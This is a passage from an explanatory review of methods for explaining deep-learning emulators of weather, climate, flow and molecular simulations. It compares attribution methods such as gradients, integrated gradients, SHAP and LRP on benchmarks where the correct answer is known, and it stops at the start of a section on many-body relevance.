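# Explaining deep-learning emulators of physical systems to scientists: the methods tried and what they reveal

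## Emulators of physical systems and what it means to explain one

An emulator, or surrogate model, predicts the same quantities as a slow physical simulation but much faster. It learns from stored simulation output or from records of the real system, mostly without using the simulation's equations. Researchers now build emulators of weather, climate, fluids, molecules and planetary orbits. Most recent ones are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of weights that training adjusts gradually. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presented a weather emulator with 36.7 million weights. Anyone with the model file can read every weight, but doing so doesn't reveal why the emulator forecasts rain for Lisbon on Thursday. Explaining an emulator means answering that kind of question and checking whether the answer is right.

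### A weather emulator at work

A conventional weather forecast is a simulation that divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture for all of them, in short time steps, on a supercomputer. In 2022 the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) took around an hour to produce a ten-day forecast. ECMWF now also runs an emulator, AIFS Single, which produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, though on a coarser grid.

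*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIFS works. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each input state includes temperature, wind, humidity and a measure of pressure at 13 levels, along with surface quantities such as soil moisture. During training, the network makes a prediction for a past date, a program computes the squared difference between the prediction and the record for that date, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that difference. AIFS went through 260,000 rounds of this training on data from 1979 to 2022.

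This record is ERA5, a reanalysis. Stations, aircraft and satellites leave gaps in measurements of the atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), forecasters fill these gaps every day by making a short forecast, which gives an estimate for every place, and then using the observations to correct it, a step known as data assimilation. A reanalysis does the same for past decades. ERA5 is therefore part measurement and part simulation, and it has errors. For example, Moldovan and colleagues gave vertical wind speed less weight in training because ERA5's values for it are inaccurate. ECMWF expects the first data from ERA5's successor, ERA6, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

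To forecast more than six hours ahead, the emulator takes its own prediction as new input, predicts the next six hours, and repeats the process. Forecasters call this a rollout. If F is the emulator, x₀ the current state and x₋₁ the state six hours ago, then x₁ = F(x₋₁, x₀), x₂ = F(x₀, x₁), and the prediction for day ten is x₄₀. Any error in x₁ affects every later prediction. A second stage of training therefore runs rollouts of growing length, up to twelve steps or three days, and adjusts the weights to reduce the accumulated error.

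These systems are in daily use. ECMWF has since moved AIFS to version 2, and an ensemble of 51 slightly different AIFS forecasts has run beside the physics-based model since July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). NOAA, the US weather agency, runs its own AI models. According to NOAA figures reported by TechSpot, a 16-day AI forecast takes 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs, excluding training.

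AIFS and GraphCast each replace a whole forecast model, while other emulators replace one component of a simulation. A climate or flow model cannot represent clouds or turbulence smaller than its grid cells, so it approximates their effects with a parameterization. A neural network can serve as the parameterization while the usual equations govern the rest. NeuralGCM, one of the models tested in *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026), couples a conventional solver with neural networks. Engineers often want an emulator that maps design parameters to a result. In *Courant*, Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues (2026) trained one on a Y-shaped ventilation duct. It predicts the flow throughout the duct from its shape, the angles of its baffle plates and the speed of the incoming air.

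How hard an emulator is to explain depends a good deal on which of these types it is. An engineer whose emulator takes three or four design parameters can vary each in turn and plot the results. GraphCast, by contrast, takes in two states, each containing about 235 million numbers (227 variables at about a million grid points). A network inside a climate model is hard to explain for a different reason, which is that its output changes the inputs it later receives from the surrounding model.

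### What scientists want from an explanation

The most obvious use of explanations is finding errors. They are useful when the output does not reveal the error, as when a correct forecast rests on a coincidence in the training data. Other errors can be seen without an explanation method. Before its 2025 revision, AIFS was a skilful forecaster but frequently predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted more convective rain, the part of the total that comes from rising warm air, than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both errors by building the limits into the last layer of the network, which now keeps rainfall from falling below zero and predicts convective rain as a fraction between 0 and 1 of the total. Precipitation scores improved by up to 12%.

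Scientists also need to decide when to rely on an emulator outside its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI weather model, trained without the strongest tropical cyclones, could not forecast Category 5 storms. It is still unclear whether emulators in general can produce events more extreme than any in their training data. Good scores on ordinary days do not settle this question, but knowing what an emulator computes might, if the computation turns out to hold for stronger storms.

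The most ambitious aim of explaining an emulator is to learn something about the system itself. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) imagine an automated search for formulas that is run on gravitational data and returns Newton's potential −GMm/r with an extra term α/r³. A physicist of Newton's time would have had to choose between blaming the search, distrusting the model and doubting Newtonian gravity, and the formula alone would not have made the choice any easier. They credit machine learning with new insight into how cosmic structure forms, but when they ask whether explainable AI has explained anything novel in high-energy physics, they answer "not yet".

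### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, terms that physicists tend to use interchangeably. They call a model interpretable to the extent that a person can follow, at least roughly, how it turns an input into a prediction. Explainability is the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge of the field, so explaining a model requires interpreting at least some of it. For example, a physicist who can describe what a certain layer of a weather emulator computes has interpreted that layer, but explaining it also requires showing that the computed quantity is the rotation of the wind.

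They hold that interpretability matters less for emulators. A black box is acceptable as long as it reproduces the original simulation, which supplies most of the scientific content. They still consider explainability essential, and think careful testing in different regimes can provide it. This is persuasive for an emulator of a simulation with known equations. It fits AIFS less well, because AIFS learned from a blend of observations and model output that no single set of equations produced.

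The vocabulary is not settled. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), a survey for engineers, defines the terms differently from the previous paper. It uses "interpretability" for the connection to real-world concepts and "explainability" for making a model's decisions transparent, often with techniques applied after the model is built.

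Both papers distinguish models that are readable by design, which Gambhir and colleagues call intrinsic, from explanations produced after training, known as post-hoc. The duct emulator of Kumar and colleagues is readable by design. Linear operations in its last stage make the predicted flow at any point exactly a constant plus a sum of contributions, each tied to an anchor point in the duct, and an engineer can plot these one by one. The emulator was more accurate than Transolver, a strong competitor, on a centrifugal pump (an error of 0.17 against 0.29), but its error was about seven times Transolver's on a standard airfoil problem. The exact sum also covers only the last stage. Each anchor's contribution depends on earlier layers, which are as opaque as those of any other network. Most emulators now in use are not readable, so only post-hoc methods are available for them, though some researchers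 argue that scientists should build readable models and give up on explaining the others.

Post-hoc methods fall into a few families. Attribution divides one prediction among its inputs, usually by comparison with a reference input such as an average field. For a weather emulator, the result is a map. Sensitivity is the gradient, the change in the output per small change in an input. If an emulator doubles the humidity, the sensitivity is always 2, while the attribution depends on how far today's humidity is from the reference. With interventions, a researcher changes the input, for instance by warming a patch of ocean, and runs the emulator again. Other methods examine the network's weights or its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. These methods include probes, which are small models trained to recover a known quantity from a hidden state, and sparse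 autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few learned parts. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces what the network does.

Each method has its own limitations. Gambhir and colleagues point out that a probe that recovers a quantity from a hidden state does not prove that the network uses that quantity. A gradient describes only the response to small changes.

### Two questions, four combinations

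An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the emulator computes. An emulator is physically consistent to the degree that its responses, and the relations between its variables, match those of the physical system. An explanation can be faithful even if the emulator is not physically consistent, and vice versa.

In a hypothetical example, two emulators predict tomorrow's rain on the seaward slope of a mountain range. Rain falls there when wind carries moist air from the sea up the slope, where the air cools and loses its water. Emulator A computes the rain from the moisture and wind over the sea. Emulator B computes it from an inland town's air pressure, which happened to fall before most wet days in the training record. For each emulator, a scientist obtains an attribution map that is supposed to show which places the forecast depends on.

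| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Physically consistent (A)** | The map marks the sea. Drying the air there, in the input, removes the rain from the forecast. | The map marks the inland town. Changing the pressure there leaves the forecast as it was. |
| **Physically inconsistent (B)** | The map marks the inland town. Changing the pressure there changes the rain. | The map marks the sea. Drying the air there leaves the forecast as it was. |

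A faithful map of B is a success because the scientist sees the inland town highlighted and knows that something is wrong. An unfaithful map of A could lead her to discard a good emulator or announce a false discovery about the town. An unfaithful map of B is dangerous because it looks like textbook meteorology, so she puts B into service and it fails on a day when the pressure inland falls without a moist wind.

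A map can therefore mark the sea even when the explanation is unfaithful and the emulator is inconsistent, so it proves neither faithfulness nor consistency. Even a map known to be faithful would not show that the emulator is consistent, because the emulator might use the moisture over the sea but respond to it far too strongly, and the map would still mark the same area. Gambhir and colleagues similarly argue that when SHAP, a widely used attribution method, shows a model relying on the expected inputs, this confirms that the model matches expectations, not that it is correct. They advise scientists to decide beforehand which results would make them reject the model, much as experimenters blind their analyses.

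Faithfulness and physical consistency need different tests. To test faithfulness, a researcher can change the inputs that the explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes as expected. To test physical consistency, a researcher compares the prediction with the physics, which requires no explanation of the emulator. Kasteleyn and colleagues, for example, measure how much the global mass of dry air, which should stay constant, drifts in percent per day. They compare the forecast's wind energy at each spatial scale with that in ERA5. They also check whether winds away from the equator fit the pressure field through geostrophic balance, the balance between pressure and the effect of the Earth's rotation. They judge this against ERA5 rather than perfect balance, because real winds also depart from it.

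Low error does not guarantee any of this. An emulator can predict a deep low-pressure system without the winds that should circle it. Training on average error also rewards blur. An emulator that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't, so a smeared-out average gets a lower error. The balances can still hold up well. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that three weather emulators come about as close to geostrophic balance as ERA5 does at the same smoothness. But such checks cover only the finished forecast. Emulator B could pass them all on most days, since its fault lies in how the forecast responds to a change in the input.

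### Why simulations are hard to explain

Most explanation methods were developed for ordinary machine-learning tasks, and Palar and colleagues survey what happens when engineers apply them to emulators. Correlated inputs are a persistent problem because many methods, including SHAP in its usual form, treat inputs as if they varied independently. In the atmosphere, pressure, wind and temperature vary together. A method that changes the pressure but not the wind gives the emulator a state that never occurs, and the emulator's output for that state may have little to do with how it handles real weather.

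Correlation also makes the explanation itself ambiguous. If two inputs always rise and fall together in the training data, an emulator that uses only one of them makes the same forecasts as an emulator that uses only the other. Palar and colleagues call the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses contradict each other. A perfectly faithful explanation of one emulator may therefore be false of another equally accurate one, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as a fact about nature. Some variants of the methods account for the dependence between inputs, but they have to estimate it from data, which is hard with millions of inputs.

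The usual explanation methods assume a response that does not change with time, and Palar and colleagues report that applications to time series in science and engineering are still uncommon. Researchers can instead explain a summary, such as the average over the period, or describe the whole time course by a few basic patterns and explain the strength of each, but both approaches lose detail. In a rollout, errors also accumulate, and the explanation of a ten-day AIFS forecast has to pass through forty applications of the same network. The inputs that matter for tomorrow may differ from those that matter for day ten, so an explanation holds only for the time span for which it was computed.

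Explanations are also least reliable in the cases that matter most to engineers and forecasters, such as structural failures and the worst storms. The training data contain the fewest examples of these cases, so the emulator's predictions are least certain there, and any explanation of them is uncertain too. An attribution map doesn't show this uncertainty, because its colours look equally sharp everywhere. Palar and colleagues want explanations to include error bars, for instance by training several emulators on resampled data and measuring how much their attributions differ. They also warn about explanations that suggest a remedy, such as "change this input slightly and the design becomes safe", because near rare failures the suggested change may be physically impossible.

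## Attribution maps tested where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real weather forecast, so researchers have tested attribution methods on artificial problems where the correct map follows from a formula. Much of the disagreement between maps arises because the methods calculate different things.

### What each method calculates

Each method explains a single number f(x), such as tomorrow's temperature in Lisbon, which the emulator computes from its inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d). The simplest method is the gradient, also known as saliency:

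∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the sensitivity to input i. To turn it into an attribution, input times gradient multiplies it by the input's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If f is a weighted sum of its inputs, this product is exactly what input i adds to the output. If f is curved, the product can be far off, because it applies the slope at x to the whole distance from zero. Integrated gradients use the average slope instead. The user chooses a reference input x′, and a program averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

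(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The function f = x₁² + 2x₂ equals 11 at the point (3, 1) and 0 at the reference point (0, 0).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Input times gradient | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The slope in the x₁ direction is 2x₁, which rises from 0 at the reference to 6 at the point. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, 3, by the distance, also 3, and gets 9. Input times gradient uses the final slope of 6 for the whole distance and gets 18. Only the integrated gradients add up to f.

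Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. SHAP is a family of programs that calculate or estimate them for machine-learning models. Suppose all inputs start at their reference values and switch to today's values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output at the moment when input i switches:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

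The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have today's values and the rest have reference values.

In the example, the Shapley values are also (9, 2), because x₁ adds 9 whether it switches before or after x₂. The two methods can differ when inputs interact. For f = x₁²·x₂ at the same point, where f = 9, integrated gradients give (6, 3), but the Shapley values are (4.5, 4.5) because neither input has any effect until the other has switched. With d inputs there are 2^d groups, so programs have to sample them or use shortcuts. KernelSHAP samples groups, while Deep SHAP calculates values for small parts of a network and passes them backwards.

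Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs access to the network's layers. It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of those shares in the same way until it reaches the inputs. Let zᵢⱼ be the value of neuron i times the weight that connects it to neuron j above, and let zⱼ be the sum of everything neuron j receives. The basic rule, called the z-rule, is:

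Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a neuron with a relevance of 2 receives +3 from one input and −1 from another, the z-rule assigns them +3 and −1. A popular variant, the α1β0 rule, uses only the positive contributions and assigns 2 and 0. Researchers have since used LRP on molecular simulations and on the weather emulator Aurora.

### The reference input

In the first example, moving the reference from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the explanation. Since f is 4 at the new reference, the difference to explain is only 7, and the contributions become (5, 2). The contribution of x₁ has fallen from 9 to 5, although the function and the input haven't changed. Both answers are correct, because they explain the output of 11 relative to different starting values, 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

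With climate data, the choice of reference can change the whole map. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a 2023 experiment by Antonios Mamalakis and others, whose network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a reference of zero degrees everywhere, the contributions covered the tropics and subtropics, broadly where the Earth is warm. With the average of 1850–1880 as the reference, the map for 2022 highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans. With the slightly warmer year 2025 as the reference, the contributions were small because together they accounted for only 0.3°C.

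Input times gradient and LRP also have a reference, although the user does not choose it. For input times gradient, the reference is zero, whose meaning depends on how the researcher prepared the data. Zero represents an average day if the inputs are departures from the average, but absolute zero if they are raw temperatures in kelvin. Even an average day can be a poor reference, because averaging many weather maps produces a smooth field that never occurs.

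### A benchmark made from a sum

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built the founding test of this kind. They invented a climate problem in which a global map of sea surface temperature determines one regional quantity. The map has 458 grid points and shows departures from the seasonal average. They drew a million artificial maps at random, with the same correlations between places as in real observations, and calculated the regional quantity for each map with a formula:

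F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ is a piecewise-linear function with five bends and random slopes. It equals zero when the local temperature is average, and no term involves more than one place, so the contribution of place i relative to an all-average map is Cᵢ(xᵢ) by definition.

Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps, without showing it the formula. On the other 100,000, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They ran the attribution methods on the network for each of these test maps and correlated the results with the true contributions. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP with the z-rule, and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output. It averaged about zero for both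 the gradient and its smoothed version.

The gradient's score is a poor measure of its quality. A contribution is roughly a slope times a temperature departure, and departures are negative as often as positive, so the gradient has the opposite sign to the contribution about half the time. Mamalakis and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity from contribution, and recommend the gradient only for sensitivity.

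For a sum like F, integrated gradients return the true contributions exactly, as in the example with x₁² and 2x₂, so they would have scored 1 instead of 0.8 if the network had learned F perfectly. The network must therefore have learned a slightly different function. Neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together, so the network could probably assign part of one patch's effect to its neighbour and lose hardly any accuracy.

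Input times gradient describes a linear model perfectly, yet its maps of the linear regression scored only about 0.55 because the regression was a poor copy of F. The benchmark score therefore depends on both the explanation and the model. A low score can mean that the explanation is unfaithful, or that it is faithful to a model that works differently from the formula.

### Circles, squares and the sign of a contribution

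The same group built another benchmark for convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in images. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) drew 500,000 images of 65 by 65 pixels containing the outlines of circles and squares, and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels. The network was right more than 99% of the time. Compared with a blank image, every square pixel counted toward the answer "squares" and every circle pixel counted against it.

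In an image where squares covered 270 pixels and a circle 180, LRP with the α1β0 rule wrongly marked all the shapes, including the circle, as evidence for squares. The rule passes back only positive contributions, so every input ends up with the same sign as the output. In a rain forecast explained this way, dry air that reduced the rain would have the same colour as the moist air that brought it. The rule had already given some inputs the wrong sign in the sea temperature benchmark, though not when Mamalakis and colleagues applied it to a linear model.

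| Method | Sea temperatures (average) | Circles and squares (example images) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, z-rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, α1β0 rule | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite rule | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable |

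The composite rule, which did best on the images, uses α1β0 in the convolutional layers and the z-rule in the layers after them. It keeps the signs and avoids most of the noise of gradient-based methods. In deep networks the gradient can jump almost at random from one pixel to the next, which is called gradient shattering. Mamalakis and colleagues found that this was severe in a network almost twice as deep, trained to count atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations. The maps from integrated gradients and the z-rule were too noisy to support any conclusion, although both methods had scored 0.8 on sea temperatures.

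They also changed the units by subtracting 1 from every pixel, which gave the shapes the value 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network so that its answers stayed the same. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with an all-zero reference and most LRP rules then gave the interiors of the shapes no contribution, because these methods cannot assign any to an input of zero. Converting kelvin to Celsius could have the same effect on a temperature map. Shifting the reference along with the data fixes the problem for integrated gradients, but input times gradient has no reference to shift.

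### Scoring a map without a known answer

In real emulators, the true contribution of each input is unknown. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, therefore scored explanations on properties that a good explanation should have. They trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to identify the decade of a global temperature map from a climate simulation of 1920–2080. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the z-rule gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, although both were explaining the same correct answer.

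The table gives their results for the fully connected network. A map that scores 0 is no better than a random one, and a map that scores 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the researchers do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Alter the inputs that the map marks as important, and see whether the prediction changes | Up to 0.6 for input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z-rule; lower for gradient methods |
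| Robustness | Add slight noise to the input, and see whether the map stays the same | 0.85–0.93 for all methods |
| Randomisation | Scramble the network's weights, and see whether the map changes | 0.58–0.99; gradient methods did best |
| Complexity | Measure whether the map concentrates on a few places | At most 0.47; attribution methods slightly ahead |
| Localisation | Check whether the map highlights a region chosen beforehand | At most 0.33 |

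No method scored best on every property. Bommer and colleagues would use the z-rule for this network, along with a gradient method such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They advise researchers to decide which properties matter for their problem and then run the tests on their own network. Scores for robustness, complexity and localisation differed between the two networks, but scores for faithfulness and randomisation followed a similar pattern in both.

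Only faithfulness and randomisation test whether a map has much to do with the network. A map that highlights only a few places is easier to read, but the network may really use the whole ocean. To test localisation, Bommer and colleagues chose the part of the North Atlantic that cools as the rest of the world warms, and they concede that the low scores may mean the region was a poor choice. If the network recognises decades by something else, a faithful map should fail this test. Higgs and colleagues point out that robustness is a doubtful goal for weather, because in an unstable atmosphere a tiny change in the input can change the forecast completely, and a correct explanation should then change too.

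### The trouble with masking

Faithfulness tests usually use masking. Bommer and colleagues used two versions. One alters the highest-ranked pixels, 1% of the map at a time up to 50%, and records how soon the network's prediction changes. The other replaces random sets of pixels with a fixed value and checks whether the change in the output is proportional to the contributions the map assigned to those pixels. The second favours attribution over gradients by design. In the x₁² example, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 9, which is the contribution given by integrated gradients, while the gradient is 6.

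More seriously, masking produces inputs unlike any in the training data. In a standardised temperature map, setting a pixel to zero gives it its average temperature. Masking a few hundred scattered pixels in an unusually warm ocean therefore leaves isolated spots of average temperature, which no climate simulation would produce. The network's output may change because it has lost useful information or because the map is unrealistic, and the test cannot distinguish these causes. Masking also only ranks methods against each other, and Mamalakis and colleagues note that the top-ranked method may still have missed the inputs that matter most.

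SHAP has the same weakness, since v(S) is the emulator's output for an input that mixes today's weather with reference values. A SHAP map can therefore do well in a masking test partly because both rely on the emulator's response to impossible weather. The map is faithful in the narrow sense that the emulator really does respond that way, but a forecaster will never see that behaviour. Integrated gradients use blends of two states, which may be just as unphysical. Higgs and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured how much such unphysical inputs distort explanations of realistic models of the Earth.

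One remedy, suggested by Higgs and colleagues, is to change inputs in groups that belong together, such as a whole low-pressure system with its winds. A talk at SciPy (2025) applied physically consistent changes to a global weather emulator under the name "physical XAI" (explainable AI). Another remedy is to train a new network without the supposedly unimportant inputs, so that no network receives a strange input. Higgs and colleagues cite a study of fine-particle pollution in which a small subset of inputs accounted for about 80% of the LRP relevance, and a network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as the original. But when inputs are correlated, the new network may reach the same accuracy by relying on different relationships, so its success does not show that the map described the original network correctly.

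### An emulator of the Lorenz equations

Higgs and colleagues avoided masking by choosing a system small enough for its equations to supply the right answer. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection, and it became the standard example of chaos. It has three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Plotted in three dimensions, the solution traces two lobes like the wings of a butterfly and switches between them at irregular intervals. A small error in the starting point makes little difference on a lobe, but near the middle it can send the forecast to the wrong lobe. The emulator, a network with three hidden layers, predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead, which takes the conventional solver 25 steps. Its predictions explain 99.99% of the variance.

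Higgs and colleagues used the equations, rather than the network, to calculate how each forecast variable responds to a small change in each starting variable. This gave a table of nine true sensitivities at every point. They then substituted these sensitivities for the network's gradient in the formulas for input times gradient and integrated gradients. They ended up with three sets of correct answers, one for each kind of method.

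The methods fell into the three groups that the formulas predict. The sizes of a method's contributions had a correlation of 0.86–0.99 with those in the right answer of its own kind (excluding the α1β0 rule), and 0.19–0.33 with those in right answers of other kinds. Near the middle of the butterfly, for example, the gradient shows that the forecast depends strongly on x and y, while input times gradient gives both almost nothing because their values there are close to zero. Input times gradient would badly mislead someone who wanted to know where forecasts are fragile. The α1β0 rule again differed from the other LRP rules, with a correlation of 0.68 with input times gradient, against 0.95 for the others.

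Higgs and colleagues also found that explanations agreed least with the equations where the emulator forecast best. On the lobes, its forecasts were very accurate but its sensitivities were often wrong, while near the middle its forecasts were worse and its sensitivities better. They attribute this to errors hardly growing on the lobes, which lets a network respond to its inputs in the wrong way and still land close to the right answer. A program computes a network's plain gradient exactly, so any difference between that gradient and the equations is due to a lack of physical consistency in the emulator.

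Geometry may partly explain the contrast. Near the middle, one direction of error growth dominates, so a network that gets this direction right will agree well with the equations overall. The link between forecast error and this geometry was also weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23. Still, this is a clear case of an accurate emulator with inaccurate sensitivities, in a system with only three variables and as much training data as needed. Repeating the comparison for a weather emulator requires an adjoint model, a program derived from a simulation's equations that computes the simulation's sensitivities.

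### Shapley values for whole fields

A computer can calculate Shapley values exactly for three inputs, but a field on a grid has thousands, and refining the grid changes the number. This is awkward for neural operators, which are emulators that accept a field sampled on any grid. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate values with a density that, like population density, can be summed over a region of any shape.

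They train a second network to predict this density. Each training step picks an input field, a point in the output and a random region. It runs the emulator with the true field inside the region and the reference outside, and measures how much the output at that point changes from its value for the reference alone. Training then adjusts the second network's weights to reduce the squared difference between that change and the predicted density summed over the region. Once trained, the second network explains a new prediction in a single pass.

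Their mathematics also connects the two methods that disagreed about x₁²·x₂. If each input is cut into thousands of thin slices and the slices are switched on in random order, about half of each input is on when half of all the slices are on. The process therefore stays close to the straight line that integrated gradients follow, and the Shapley values move from (4.5, 4.5) to (6, 3). This is why the two methods give nearly the same map for a smooth emulator on a fine grid.

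The experiments mostly support this. On the Burgers equation, a simple model of flow with steep fronts, Stiller and colleagues compared fast methods with a computationally intensive estimate of the Shapley values on 1,024 grid points. Integrated gradients reached a correlation of 0.96 with that estimate, and OperatorSHAP reached 0.90. KernelSHAP reached only 0.05 with about 2,000 runs of the emulator per explanation, which suggests that ordinary SHAP would work poorly on the roughly 470 million numbers in a GraphCast input. Integrated gradients need no extra training, whereas OperatorSHAP must produce 11,000 to 370,000 explanations before it saves more computation than its training used. OperatorSHAP is the better choice for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a value passes a threshold, because the gradient of such an output is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients therefore return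 an empty map.

These comparisons check one estimate against another, but Stiller and colleagues also used two equations with exact solutions. When heat spreads, the temperature at a point is a weighted average of the initial temperatures around it, so the correct density is a smooth bump centred on that point, multiplied by the initial temperatures. OperatorSHAP reproduced this density. When a constant wind of speed c carries a substance along, the amount at point x after time t is the amount that was at x − ct at the start, so the whole contribution comes from that upwind point. OperatorSHAP marked the upwind point, but for one emulator it put an even higher spike at x.

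Stiller and colleagues traced the spike to the emulator's shortcut connections, which carry the input at each point straight to the output at the same point. If they are right, the map is faithful and the emulator is physically inconsistent. Without the exact solution, a scientist could easily have mistaken the spike for an error in the explanation. The researchers mostly used a field of zeros as the reference, and they acknowledge that this sometimes creates implausible inputs that the emulator handles badly.

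### What a satellite should see

For some emulators in practical use, we know from physics which inputs should matter, but not exactly how much each contributes. *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning* (Howard, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes one such emulator. The original model calculates what a satellite instrument would measure, given the temperature, moisture and clouds below it. Forecasters need this calculation to compare satellite data with their forecasts, but it is so slow that NOAA's system uses only 0.02% of the observations from the imager studied in the paper. The emulator takes 1,166 inputs and predicts ten infrared channels. It runs about five times faster than the original, with a typical error of 0.3°C.

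Howard and colleagues calculated SHAP values for 1,000 clear and 1,000 cloudy scenes. The instrument has three channels for water vapour at high, middle and low levels, and in each one the contribution of water vapour peaked at the matching level. Ozone mattered most in the channel designed to detect it. The height of the sun had a large effect in the one channel that picks up reflected sunlight and little in the others. They conclude that the emulator learned the relevant physics and did not just memorise its data.

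The maps rule out some crude errors, such as an emulator that predicts the ozone channel from clouds. But they show average magnitudes without signs, so an emulator that responded to water vapour at the right height but in the wrong direction would produce the same map. All the data came from a single month, February to March 2022, and the test scenes were drawn at random from the same weeks as the training scenes. It is reasonable to hope that the emulator behaves well in other seasons, but this was not tested.

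A direct comparison of sensitivities found an error that the SHAP values did not show. Howard and colleagues calculated how each water vapour channel responds to moisture at each height, in both the emulator and the original model. The two agreed fairly well in the lower atmosphere but diverged above 200 hPa (roughly 12 kilometres). They think this is unlikely to matter, because water vapour at those heights had almost no SHAP contribution. But a contribution depends on how far an input departs from its reference. The air at those heights is always dry, so the emulator had almost no variation to learn from and SHAP had almost nothing to attribute. If a volcanic eruption lifted water vapour into the stratosphere, the contribution could become large, and the emulator would be using a response it had never properly learned.

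## Molecular simulations: splitting a learned energy into two-body and three-body terms

Attribution maps give each input a separate share of a prediction, which is awkward when inputs act jointly, as in f = x₁²·x₂. In molecular simulations, chemists most want to know about these joint effects, so researchers developed a method that assigns contributions to pairs and triplets of particles.

### Learned energy functions

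A molecular simulation moves atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). At each step, a program calculates the energy E of the atoms' current arrangement and the force on each atom, F = −∂E/∂r, where r is the atom's position. Quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy are accurate but slow. A neural network potential is an emulator that predicts the energy from the atoms' types and positions. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026) notes that these networks have grown to millions and even billions of parameters and moved away from the physically interpretable designs of early models.

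A coarse-grained potential saves more time by treating groups of atoms as single beads. Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, trained such potentials on all-atom simulations of methane, water and a small protein. Each methane molecule, water molecule and amino acid became one bead. Training adjusted the network until its forces on the beads matched those in the all-atom simulation. The network learns an average force because many arrangements of atoms give the same arrangement of beads. Its energy is, strictly speaking, a free energy, which includes the effects of everything left out, such as the water around the protein.

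Chemists usually think of energy as a sum:

E = Σ V₁(i) + Σ V₂(i, j) + Σ V₃(i, j, k) + …

V₁ is the energy of a particle on its own, and V₂ is what a pair adds to the energies of its two particles. V₃ is the part of a triplet's energy not covered by its particles and pairs. Conventional simulations use fixed formulas for terms like these. For atoms that aren't bonded to each other, they mostly use pair terms, so a chemist can look up how strongly two atoms attract each other. Coarse-graining makes the higher-order terms more important. A water bead has no hydrogen atoms, so the direction of hydrogen bonds can only appear as a preference for certain angles between three beads.

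Most of these studies use graph neural networks, which don't compute the two-body and three-body terms separately. Each bead starts with a vector that depends on its type. In each layer, the bead receives messages from all beads within a cutoff distance, and a nonlinear function combines them with its own vector. After the last layer, the network converts each bead's vector into an energy and adds up the energies. By then, every vector mixes information from the bead's neighbours and their neighbours, and no number in the network is the energy of a particular pair.

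### Following relevance from bead to bead

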